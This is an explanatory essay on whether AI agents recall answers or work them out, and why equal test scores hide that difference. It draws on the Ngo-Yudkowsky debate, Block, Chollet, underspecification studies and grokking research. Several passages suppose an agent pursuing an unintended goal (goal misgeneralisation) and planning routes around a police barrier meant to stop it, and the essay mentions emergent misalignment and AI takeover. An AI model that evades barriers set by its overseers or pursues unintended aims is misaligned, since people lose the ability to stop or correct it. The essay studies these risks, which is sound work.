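# First-principles reasoning, pattern-matching and catastrophic risk in AI agents with equal task scores

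## The question and the words it needs

An AI agent can do well at a task by recalling answers, or patterns close to them, from its training, or by working answers out from a general understanding of its situation. People who study AI safety care which one an agent does, because both can earn the same score on the same test, yet the agents may act very differently when something comes up that neither the training nor the test contained. The resulting harm is usually small when an agent drafts letters, but it can be very large when an agent runs code on other people's computers or controls equipment.

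Two hypothetical delivery agents work in the same town. Their operator has a list of 1,000 known trips, each with a starting point and a destination. Both agents complete every trip, so both score 100%, but their internal workings have little in common.

One of them, the table agent, has a table that lists the turns for each trip. It looks up the trip and follows the turns. The other, the map agent, has a street map that lists the junctions, the streets that join them and the length of each street, but it stores no routes. It runs a search for every trip. It repeatedly takes the shortest partial path it has found so far, extends that path along each street leading on from its end, and drops any path that reaches a junction by a longer way than another path does. It stops when the shortest path it has ends at the destination.

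If a street used by 40 of the 1,000 stored routes is closed, the table agent gets stuck at the barrier on those 40 trips, because its row for each trip contains no detour, and its score drops to 96%. The map agent needs only one correction, the removal of the closed street from its map, which could come from the operator or from the agent's own camera. Its next search then returns the shortest remaining route, and its score stays at 100% unless the closure has cut off an address.

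The agents differ even more when the destination is new. If the town has 500 addresses, there are 500 × 499 = 249,500 possible trips between them, and the table covers 0.4% of these. The table agent has no row for the rest. The map agent can reach any address on its map, whether the destination comes from the operator, a customer, a thief with the operator's password, or a fault in the agent's own software. Its search takes a destination as input, and the map doesn't rank destinations.

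The map agent can also be the worse driver. Suppose its map shows a bridge that collapsed years ago, and none of the 1,000 trips crosses it. The agent still gets a perfect score, but every later route it plans over that bridge will be wrong. If the table agent's routes came from people who drove them, it may avoid the bridge even though nothing inside it represents the reason.

### Training and scores

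Anyone can look inside these two agents to see the method each uses, because people wrote the table and drew the map. Most current AI systems do not allow this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers build them by deep learning, in which a program learns a task from examples and nobody writes instructions for it. The program is a network of simple connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Training repeats this process very many times, and the resulting network is called a model.

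To train a delivery agent, the developer would give the network a trip, compare the turns it produces with a good route, adjust the weights slightly to bring its turns closer to that route, and move on to the next trip. After enough passes through the list, the network gets 1,000 out of 1,000. Its weights might then work like the table, like the map, or like some unnamed mixture of the two. The developer chose the examples and how to mark them, but the training procedure found the method, which appears in the file only as a very long list of numbers.

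The training distribution is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each occurs. The frequencies matter as much as the range. If nine trips in ten go to the town centre, mistakes in the outskirts have little influence on the weights. If streets close once in ten years, the examples may include no closures.

Task fit is how well an agent performs on the situations that its training or its test contained. Developers usually measure it by scoring the model on held-out examples, which they set aside before training and don't use to adjust the weights. If they train on 800 trips and hold out 200, a table that only stored the 800 training trips would get none of the 200 right. A held-out score therefore reveals when an agent has only stored its training examples.

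The held-out trips are a weaker test than one might hope. Suppose most held-out addresses are next door to an address in the training set. An agent can then do very well without a map by looking up the nearest stored address, following that route and driving slightly further. All 200 held-out trips also took place in the same town as the training trips, with the same streets open.

Generalisation is what a trained system does on inputs that its training did not include. The term does not imply success, so a driving agent that meets an unfamiliar barrier is generalising whether it stops, finds a detour or drives through. The new inputs may differ slightly from the training data, such as the house next door to one the agent has already visited, or greatly, such as a town where people drive on the other side of the road. A good held-out score is evidence about how the agent handles the slight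 differences.

### Language models and agents

Most current debate centres on language models, which are networks trained to predict how a text continues, one short piece at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides their development into stages. In pre-training, developers train the network on a very large amount of material, much of it from the internet, to produce a base model with broad information about the world. In post-training, they refine this model, partly with further examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards may follow human preferences or, for mathematics and code, depend on whether the answer is correct.

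A language model's training distribution is hard to describe, even roughly. The delivery operator can read through 1,000 trips, but nobody can read through all the text used to train a large model. Outsiders also know little about how companies develop their most advanced models. A researcher who gives such a model a new question often cannot tell whether the training text already contained something very similar, and so whether the table had a row for it.

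Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same report illustrates this with two replies, adapted from real ones, to a riddle whose solution is a coffee bean. A model without a chain of thought answered that it was a sugar cube, and explained the clue about darkness, which did not fit, by saying that sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on the beans as the best fit. It was searching in words, much as the map agent searches through streets. Researchers have to test separately whether the written steps actually produced the answer.

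*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, adapt as it works, and affect its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. Developers usually build an agent by connecting a language model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. The table agent barely qualifies under the Consensus definition because it doesn't plan or adapt, though an operator who had watched only the 1,000 trips could not have known that.

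### The conversations of September 2021

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, put the question in roughly this form in September 2021. They typed in a chatroom, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moderated. MIRI later published the logs with very little editing. According to the dates in the logs, from 5 to 12 September the two men discussed how difficult alignment is. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. They turned to the growth of AI capabilities on 14 September, and on 25 September Ngo set out his own view in writing for Yudkowsky and others to comment on. Filan and Ngo went back over the conversations the following March in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022). They also discussed Ngo's report on the safety of artificial general intelligence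 (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The "first principles" in Filan's title are Ngo's starting points as an analyst, not an AI's reasoning from first principles.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could be excellent at mathematics or science without coming close to being able to take over the world. Ngo thought it could, because an AI might prove theorems far beyond the human level, or do valuable research, and still have no goals concerning the outside world. Yudkowsky thought that very difficult research needs much the same abilities as gaining power, so training that produces the first will by default come close to producing the second. He did not claim that the two could never be separated, and he allowed that a machine with a vast number of shallow patterns and a deep enough search might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach.

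The difference between recalling an answer and working it out came up in the dispute largely through discussion of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Yudkowsky thought it contained an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns interacting with one another, and he expected dangerous systems to contain something deeper. Ngo noted that it could do some reasoning tasks while hardly seeming to pursue any goals, and he counted that as some evidence for his side.

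GPT-3 was far weaker than the models of 2026. Ngo mentioned that it lost coherence when it ran for long, and Yudkowsky did not object. By 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, in a structured test setting. Agents that search the web, develop software and make purchases online were already in use. Remarks in the 2021 logs about GPT-3's limits are therefore no guide to present systems, but the disagreement never depended on GPT-3 being weak. If anything, the disagreement has become easier to study, because people can now examine strong mathematical systems.

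### Method and aim

Two questions are tangled together here, and an answer to one does not give an answer to the other.

One question is how the agent gets its answers, which affects what it can still do when the situation changes. Researchers call the ability to stay competent outside the training distribution "capability generalisation". The map agent generalises well within its town, while the table agent barely generalises at all.

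The other question is about the agent's goal generalisation, which is what it would aim for in a new situation. Suppose that on all 1,000 trips the address on the parcel was also the home of the customer who paid for it. An agent that heads for the address on the parcel and an agent that heads for the paying customer's home would both score 100%. Then a customer sends a gift to a friend. Two map agents with identical maps and searches could now drive to different houses, each by the best available route. If the developers meant the parcel to reach the friend, the agent that takes it to the customer's home shows goal misgeneralisation, meaning that it is still competent but pursues an aim its developers did not mean to instil. Inspecting its map could not have revealed this, because the map had no errors.

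Either question can matter when the stakes are high. A table agent can kill someone by following a stored turn onto a bridge that no longer exists, even if it has no aim. But it can only follow the turns stored in its table. A map agent with the wrong destination will get there, and the search that routes it around roadworks will also route it around a police barrier meant to stop it, once that barrier is on the map.

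## The difference between recalling an answer and working it out

Most systems fall somewhere between the extremes of the table agent and the map agent. Multiplication shows this range more clearly than deliveries do, because the right answers are undisputed and the cases are easy to count.

### Four ways to get an answer

A clerk who often multiplies two-digit numbers could keep a table of all their products. To find 43 × 37, the clerk goes to the row for 43 and the column for 37 and reads off 1,591. The clerk does no multiplication, because whoever filled in the table did it beforehand. A looser kind of recall uses the nearest stored case when the exact one is missing. This works when similar questions have similar answers, but it works badly for multiplication, since using the entry for 43 × 37 to answer 43 × 38 gives a result that is 43 too low.

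A clerk without the sheet might know some tricks, such as finding 11 times a two-digit number by adding its digits and putting the sum between them. For 23 × 11, this gives 253. The trick is a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers over a limited range of cases without representing why they are right. It works for the 45 of the 90 two-digit numbers whose digits add up to nine or less. For 78 it gives 7,158 instead of 858, and it includes no step that would reveal the error.

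A collection of heuristics can produce surprisingly convincing conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum devised to imitate a psychiatrist. It looks for key words in what the user types and ranks them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if the user types that their father is afraid of everybody, the program asks about the father. If it finds no key word, it returns to an earlier sentence that contained "my", and if that fails it uses a stock reply. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. Block adds that it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

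In long multiplication, the clerk multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, writes each result in its proper column, and adds up the columns, carrying where necessary. This gives the right answer for any two whole numbers because a digit's column determines which power of ten it counts. The procedure still relies on a small memorized table, the hundred products from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9.

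Suppose someone asks the clerk which two prime numbers multiply to give 1,591. Long multiplication doesn't lead to the answer, but the clerk can search for it by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, dropping each prime that doesn't divide 1,591. The twelfth prime, 37, does divide it and leaves 43. Like the delivery agent's street map, the rules of arithmetic are a model of the situation, which the clerk uses to predict what each candidate would give. A search can also be written down as a procedure, but unlike long multiplication, it generates many candidates, most of which fail, and keeps whatever meets a goal, so a person can change the goal without changing the method.

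Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses these numbers, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm fairly easily that 43 × 37 is 1,591, for instance by working out 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that much of what people mean by knowing something is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. On that view, saying that an agent "can work things out" means little without saying which things. For example, a delivery agent might reason soundly about routes but rely on a short memorised list to identify dangerous parcels.

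### Storage, computation and reach

The four ways differ by degree on three measures. Storage is how much a method keeps for each case it covers. Computation is how much work it does after receiving the question. Reach is how far from its stored cases it still gives right answers.

A table for multiplying any two numbers of up to n digits needs 10^(2n) entries, because there are 10^n such numbers, counting zero. For n = 2 that is 10,000 entries, which would fit in a booklet. For n = 10 it is 10^20, and a machine writing a billion entries a second would take more than 3,000 years to fill in the table. Storing pairs such as 43 × 37 and 37 × 43 only once would save nearly half the entries, but each extra digit would still make the table about 100 times larger. The instructions for long multiplication stay the same length for every n.

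But the procedure takes more computation. It needs 4 single-digit multiplications for a pair of two-digit numbers and 100 for a pair of ten-digit numbers, plus the additions, while the table always needs one look-up. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a way to gain speed by using more memory, and treats a value someone knows by heart as a small lookup table.

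People can answer quickly without recalling the answer, as two examples from Aaronson show. Many people have come across the fact that 91 is not prime but still need a moment to remember it. They see at once that 83,190 is not prime because it ends in zero, though almost nobody has come across that fact before.

Reach is the hardest measure to define. A table for two-digit numbers contains nothing about three-digit ones, so its reach is zero. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes three levels of generalisation beyond this. Local generalisation covers new cases from a familiar distribution, such as unseen photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs. Broad generalisation covers situations in some field that the system's makers could not foresee, such as making coffee in a strange kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers tasks that share only abstract features with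 anything the system has met before. Chollet also distinguishes cases that are new to the system from cases that are new to both the system and its developer, since a program may handle inputs it has never received only because its programmer foresaw them. By his standard, a sorting program that someone has proved correct doesn't generalise at all, because its inputs leave it no uncertainty to deal with.

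A method can move along these measures in small steps. With a rule for carrying, the trick for multiplying by 11 works for all 90 two-digit numbers. If the clerk also adds every pair of neighbouring digits, it works for numbers of any length (352 × 11 is 3,872). These two changes turn a heuristic that covered 45 cases into a procedure that covers infinitely many. So a small change in the method can cause a very large change in what it can do, even though the difference between recall and working out is one of degree.

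Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* mocks the hope that a system will be able to answer new questions if it just stores more facts. Its characters don't know how addition works, so they build calculators out of stored facts, such as the sum of twenty-one and three. Some of them expect real addition to emerge once the network holds enough of these facts. The criticism applies to a lookup table, but training can turn a network into something other than a table, and researchers who have traced how language models add numbers have found more than stored sums.

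### A machine that stores every conversation

Block used his main example, an extreme case of storage, to argue against a view of intelligence that grew out of Alan Turing's 1950 test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The version of this view that Block thought hardest to refute holds that anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent.

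Block describes a machine that has this capacity. A huge team first lists every conversation that two parties could type within an hour, and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies make sense whatever the judge says, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a member of the team thought of that pun for that conversation.

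Block concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one of them is intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is intelligent. He compares his conversation machine to a man named Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. People stop admiring Jones when they learn how he does it, although his moves are as good as before. Block rejects the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its answers would be its own, much as a child's are, whereas the conversation machine only repeats answers that people produced.

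Nobody could build the conversation machine, because Block puts the number of conversations at about 10^1500, more than there are particles in the universe. But he argues that it only has to be conceivable, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a memorizing machine could handle. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he estimates that each word carries 5 bits of information, so speech carries about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra bit doubles the number of conversations to store, so every extra second makes the store about 100,000 times larger. A store of N bits can therefore handle log₂(N) ÷ 16.7 seconds of conversation. If it filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about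 1.6 × 10^−35 metres across, it could handle about 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add just over half a second. The time signals need to cross the store reduces the 37-second limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, could handle less than six seconds.

A program that fits inside a building and talks sensibly for an hour therefore can't be a table of conversations. It has to produce its replies from something far smaller, which amounts to compressing the conversations. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, made a related argument in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, a reply to John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but replies in Chinese by following a manual. In an example of Levesque's reported by 3:AM Magazine, a manual for adding twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10^200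 entries, because there are 10^10 choices for each number, so someone who gets such sums right using one small book must be adding.

Aaronson reports that Searle's critics go on to argue that explaining how a compact, efficient program could hold a conversation requires supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on whether such a program would have a mind.

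Someone judging an AI agent can accept both Block's point and the point about compression. Good behaviour doesn't prove how an agent works, but good behaviour over a very large range of questions makes a pure lookup table hard to believe. The judges have to actually test a large range, though, because a small table could answer questions drawn only from a small part of English. Compression also doesn't have to mean reasoning, because a heuristic compresses too. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as most people, since people get bored and misread things. He admits that such tricks only delay the explosion in the table's size.

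Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected to the toaster remark. McDermott (2013) argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the table doesn't need a team of writers. If cognitive science one day produced a program that models a human mind, an automatic process could turn that program into a table with the same replies. In his view, anyone who calls the program intelligent should say the same of the table, because the table is only an optimised version of the program. He may be right about intelligence, but the table still has no replies after the sixtieth minute, because all the working out took place before the conversation began.

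### Chess by search and chess by recognition

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on computation, while Block's machine relies on stored answers. Deep Blue evaluated hundreds of millions of positions a second, according to KUER (2014). A program of this type lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for several moves ahead. It scores the resulting positions. It then assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

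By the definitions used here, the chess program works out its moves, because it can find a good move in a position that nobody has stored. Some people would still hesitate to call this reasoning, since the program seems to have no insight into the game. The rules of chess give it an exact model, but its search rarely reaches checkmate, so it judges unfinished positions with a heuristic formula that programmers supplied in advance.

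An expert chess player may see a strong move at once because the position resembles others from past games. Chollet quotes the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, who wrote in 1973 that studies of human players had found reasoning and search, complex perception and memory, and several kinds of learning, including study from books. So the expert remembers a great deal, examines far fewer positions than Deep Blue did, and still calculates when recognition isn't enough.

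If pawns were suddenly allowed to move backwards, the expert would play worse than usual but could probably play a reasonable game that same evening. Deep Blue would need its programmers to rewrite its rules. Within chess, Deep Blue relied far less than the expert does on having seen a similar position before. But Chollet points out that neither the machine nor what its builders learned from making it was any use outside chess and similar board games.

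### Why skill does not measure intelligence

A machine can be good at chess without the wide range of abilities that people draw on to play it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, and could have used them to learn many other things. According to Chollet, many people in the 1970s thought that chess required the whole range of rational thought.

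Chollet says that developers can raise a system's skill by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. He illustrates the second method with a table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. If the developer can generate unlimited examples, as with a video game, the table can reach any level of skill once the examples lie close enough together. But its ability to generalise never improves, because that depends entirely on the fixed rule for deciding which situations count as near.

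His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters, and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions within days found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get equal practice at tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. In his formal version, an intelligent system produces a "skill program", and only that program is tested. For a neural network, the training method is part of the intelligent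 system, and the finished network is the skill program. A test score describes the finished network, and it can show how efficiently the training method produced that network only if the tester also knows how much prior knowledge and experience went into it.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that this efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that it is one sign of it. Chollet says he wanted a definition that researchers could use, and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition.

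The definition also concerns how efficiently a system learns, which is slightly different from whether the finished agent recalls answers or works them out. If a system learns to multiply numbers of any length from fifty examples, it can't have stored the answers, so efficient learning is good evidence of working out. But a network that needed a billion examples might also have learned a perfectly general procedure, and a user who only wants correct answers has no reason to care how long the training took.

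In 2019 Chollet thought, based on the evidence, that deep learning systems were close to his nearest-match table. He allowed that later methods might do better, but said researchers would have to show this by measuring generalisation rather than skill. He published a set of puzzles called ARC for that purpose, and the ARC Prize Foundation has since verified scores above 97% on the first version. We therefore can't assume that his judgement of the 2019 systems applies to the models of 2026.

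### How much people work out

People don't seem to reason from first principles much either. Engineers and doctors spend most of their work applying concepts that someone else developed and taught them. Forming a new concept is slow and rare. People had watched things fall for thousands of years before Newton formulated his laws, and students still struggle with those laws even when a teacher explains them.

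Some of what looks like reasoning in people is also narrower than it seems. Chollet describes experiments in which people look for the shortest route through a set of points. When there are few points, they quickly find a route that is nearly the best. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point. A search over possible routes could handle either goal, but people seem to rely on perceptual strategies that suit short routes. Chollet connects these strategies with brain mechanisms that evolved for navigation. He thinks humans start life with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space, and that these assumptions are why they can learn some things so fast.

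This is a good objection to the view that people reason and machines merely match patterns. It also rules out a reasoner who starts from nothing, since even long multiplication depends on a hundred memorised products.

A concept learned from others is very different from a stored answer. Children who learn long multiplication from a teacher remember only a small set of steps, but they can use them to multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before. The result is the same as if they had invented the method themselves.

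Working out an answer in practice usually depends on having the right concepts. Aaronson gives the example of trying to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. Standard search programs, given this as a logic problem, try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of holes. A person counts the pigeons and the holes and sees that it can't be done. The person probably learned that argument at school or from a book, and it works just as well for a million pigeons. By the definition used here, the search programs were also working the answer out, but they would never have finished.

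The useful question about an agent is whether it can combine its concepts correctly in a situation that none of them came from. A driver who learned about closed streets in one town and one-way systems in another can usually handle both together in a third. Most people can do this in some fields but not others, and an AI agent may be just as uneven.

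## Why equal scores leave the method open

A test score measures the number of right answers, and many different rules can give the same right answers to any finite list of questions. In a small enough case, one can count those rules.

Ten binary digits give 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs, which can be read as the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. A yes/no function gives one answer for each number. If a developer labels the numbers from 0 to 999, with "yes" for even and "no" for odd, each label rules out half of the remaining functions. After 1,000 labels, 2^24 = 16,777,216 functions still fit. All of them score perfectly on the labelled numbers, and together they include every possible way of answering the other 24.

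One of these functions returns yes for every even number. Another returns yes for even numbers below 1,000 and no for everything else, so the two differ on twelve numbers, starting with 1,000 and 1,002. Nearly all the rest have no short description. For each unlabelled number, exactly half of the functions return yes, so the labels give no reason to prefer either answer without an assumption about which functions are more likely.

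Holding some labels back for a test doesn't remove the problem. If the developer trains a model on 800 of the numbers and tests it on the other 200, a model that gets everything right could still be any of the same 16,777,216. Ten digits is also a very short input. With 100 digits there are more than 10^30 inputs, and a billion labels would cover less than one in 10^21 of them.

The labels don't settle which function comes out of training. That also depends on the training method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to find some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. This bias depends on the design of the network and any penalties the developer adds, but also on details that developers usually set at random, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

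### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much those random details can matter. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on the same task, which was to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies started with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers.

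Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from the same collection. They also tended to make the same mistakes. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

The researchers then used a test that McCoy and others had designed to defeat certain heuristics. One is to answer "it follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. That works well on ordinary examples, but it fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and the object: "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps of this kind, where guessing would have given 50%, the worst copy got 0% right and the best got 66%, with an average of 19%.

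The best copy therefore did only somewhat better than guessing, so even the highest-scoring copies hadn't reliably learned the grammar. On sentences such as "the student was stopped by the doctor", which doesn't imply that the student stopped the doctor, no copy got more than 4% right. BERT and its training data seem to have pushed every copy towards the word-matching heuristic, with chance deciding how far each one departed from it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training could stop at many equally good places, so small accidents determined where each copy ended up.

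A later result fits that explanation. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the error on the training examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 copies by whether low ground connected them. This gave essentially the same groups as sorting the copies by their scores on the word-overlap examples. So the copies that relied on word matching had settled in different valleys from those that made some use of word order.

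An operator can't solve this by keeping the copy with the best held-out score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the smaller standard version of BERT on another sentence task. The top 15% of copies on one held-out set did only 0.09% better than average on a second, because most of the apparent difference between copies came from the particular examples in the set. The larger version of BERT was less stable, and its copies had real differences in performance, with an estimated standard deviation of about 2 percentage points even on familiar kinds of input.

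### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution.

The simplest case in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early data determine only that difference. If it is 0.3 a day, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both fit perfectly. But when the equations are run forward, about 3% of the population are ill at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. In their own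 simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found two perfect fits whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Which fit the computer returned depended on the value of D at which it started searching.

They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a bad method scores higher on the data. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion that worries them, and one program for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. A program that ignored the ink would have scored lower on that data. In an underspecified case, a sound model is among those with equally good scores, but the training procedure may return a different one.

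The team looked for such cases by repeating the same training with different random seeds and comparing the copies on inputs unlike the training data. Fifty copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, their average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' ordinary scores did not reliably predict which would score best on damaged images.

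The team also trained ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The copies did about equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A clinic that bought one copy could not have told from its score on familiar cameras whether it was one of the more accurate ones on the new type. In another experiment, 100 language models built on BERT rated the similarity of pairs of sentences, and their ratings matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The models differed much more in how closely their associations between professions and gender followed American employment figures (correlations of 0.3 to 0.7).

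These experiments are old and used small models. The largest BERT has 340 million weights, and the spread among its copies doesn't measure how much two trainings of a 2026 language model would differ. McCoy and colleagues thought that training data covering more kinds of sentence might reduce the spread, and a model trained on far more text than BERT has also been trained on far more sentences about doctors visiting lawyers. But D'Amour and colleagues still found a spread among 30 copies of a much stronger image classifier trained on a far larger collection of pictures. More recent work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, also concerns a choice between a narrow and a general solution that both fit the data. With more data, the copies probably still disagree, but on rarer inputs. To find out, a developer has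 to train the same model several times and compare the copies on unfamiliar cases.

### Addition on a clock

So far, we have guessed each model's method from its errors. In one small task, researchers watched a network change its method during training and worked out what the new method was.

The task is addition modulo a prime number, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. With 113 in place of twelve, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. Alethea Power and colleagues had noticed that networks trained on tasks like this one would get every training example right but nearly every other example wrong for a long time. Then, with no new data, the networks would start to get the others right too. They called this grokking.

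In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reproduced grokking with a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. They trained it to add pairs of numbers, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

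By then the network was adding with trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of w times the number, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. For the two inputs a and b, it holds the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb. It then combines them using two identities from school mathematics:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

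sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the position reached by turning through both angles, one after the other. A turn that goes past the full circle starts again from the beginning, which is exactly what addition modulo 113 requires. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but with a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is eight too high would score only about 1.4.

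Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depended on this procedure. Its errors got much worse when they deleted any one of the five frequencies from its output, and smaller when they deleted everything except those five. The network is working the sums out by the definition used here, although it still stores a sine and a cosine for each number on each circle. Those come to 1,130 values, while a table of all the sums would need 12,769.

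Once the team knew the procedure, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it built the trigonometric procedure and increasingly relied on it, but its errors on both the training and test pairs barely changed because the memorised answers still interfered with its output. Nobody could have seen this steady change in method from the scores during those 8,000 passes. Test accuracy jumped only in the last stage, up to about pass 14,000, as the memorised answers faded.

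A perfect score on every pair also doesn't imply that a network uses this particular procedure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, can solve the task without these identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network other than Nanda's, an image generator that had learned to do the sums with pictures of numbers.

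### Why the general procedure took over

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why the weights kept changing after the network had every training pair right.

A network gives every possible answer a score. Even when the right answer already scores highest, training lowers the error further by widening the gap between its score and the others. Larger weights widen the gap, but developers often add a penalty called weight decay, which grows with the sum of the squared weights. Training then minimises the error plus the penalty, so it strengthens whichever mechanism produces the largest scores with the least weight, a property Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

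A mechanism that memorises needs more weight for each additional example, while the general trigonometric procedure does not, because it already gives the right answer. With very few examples, memorising needs less weight overall. Above some critical number of examples, the general procedure needs less, and training gradually shifts weight to it. The long delay occurs because the general procedure also takes longer to learn.

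They tested both parts of this. To study memorising alone, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. The weight these networks needed for a given score rose with the number of examples, but it did not rise in networks that had learned the general procedure.

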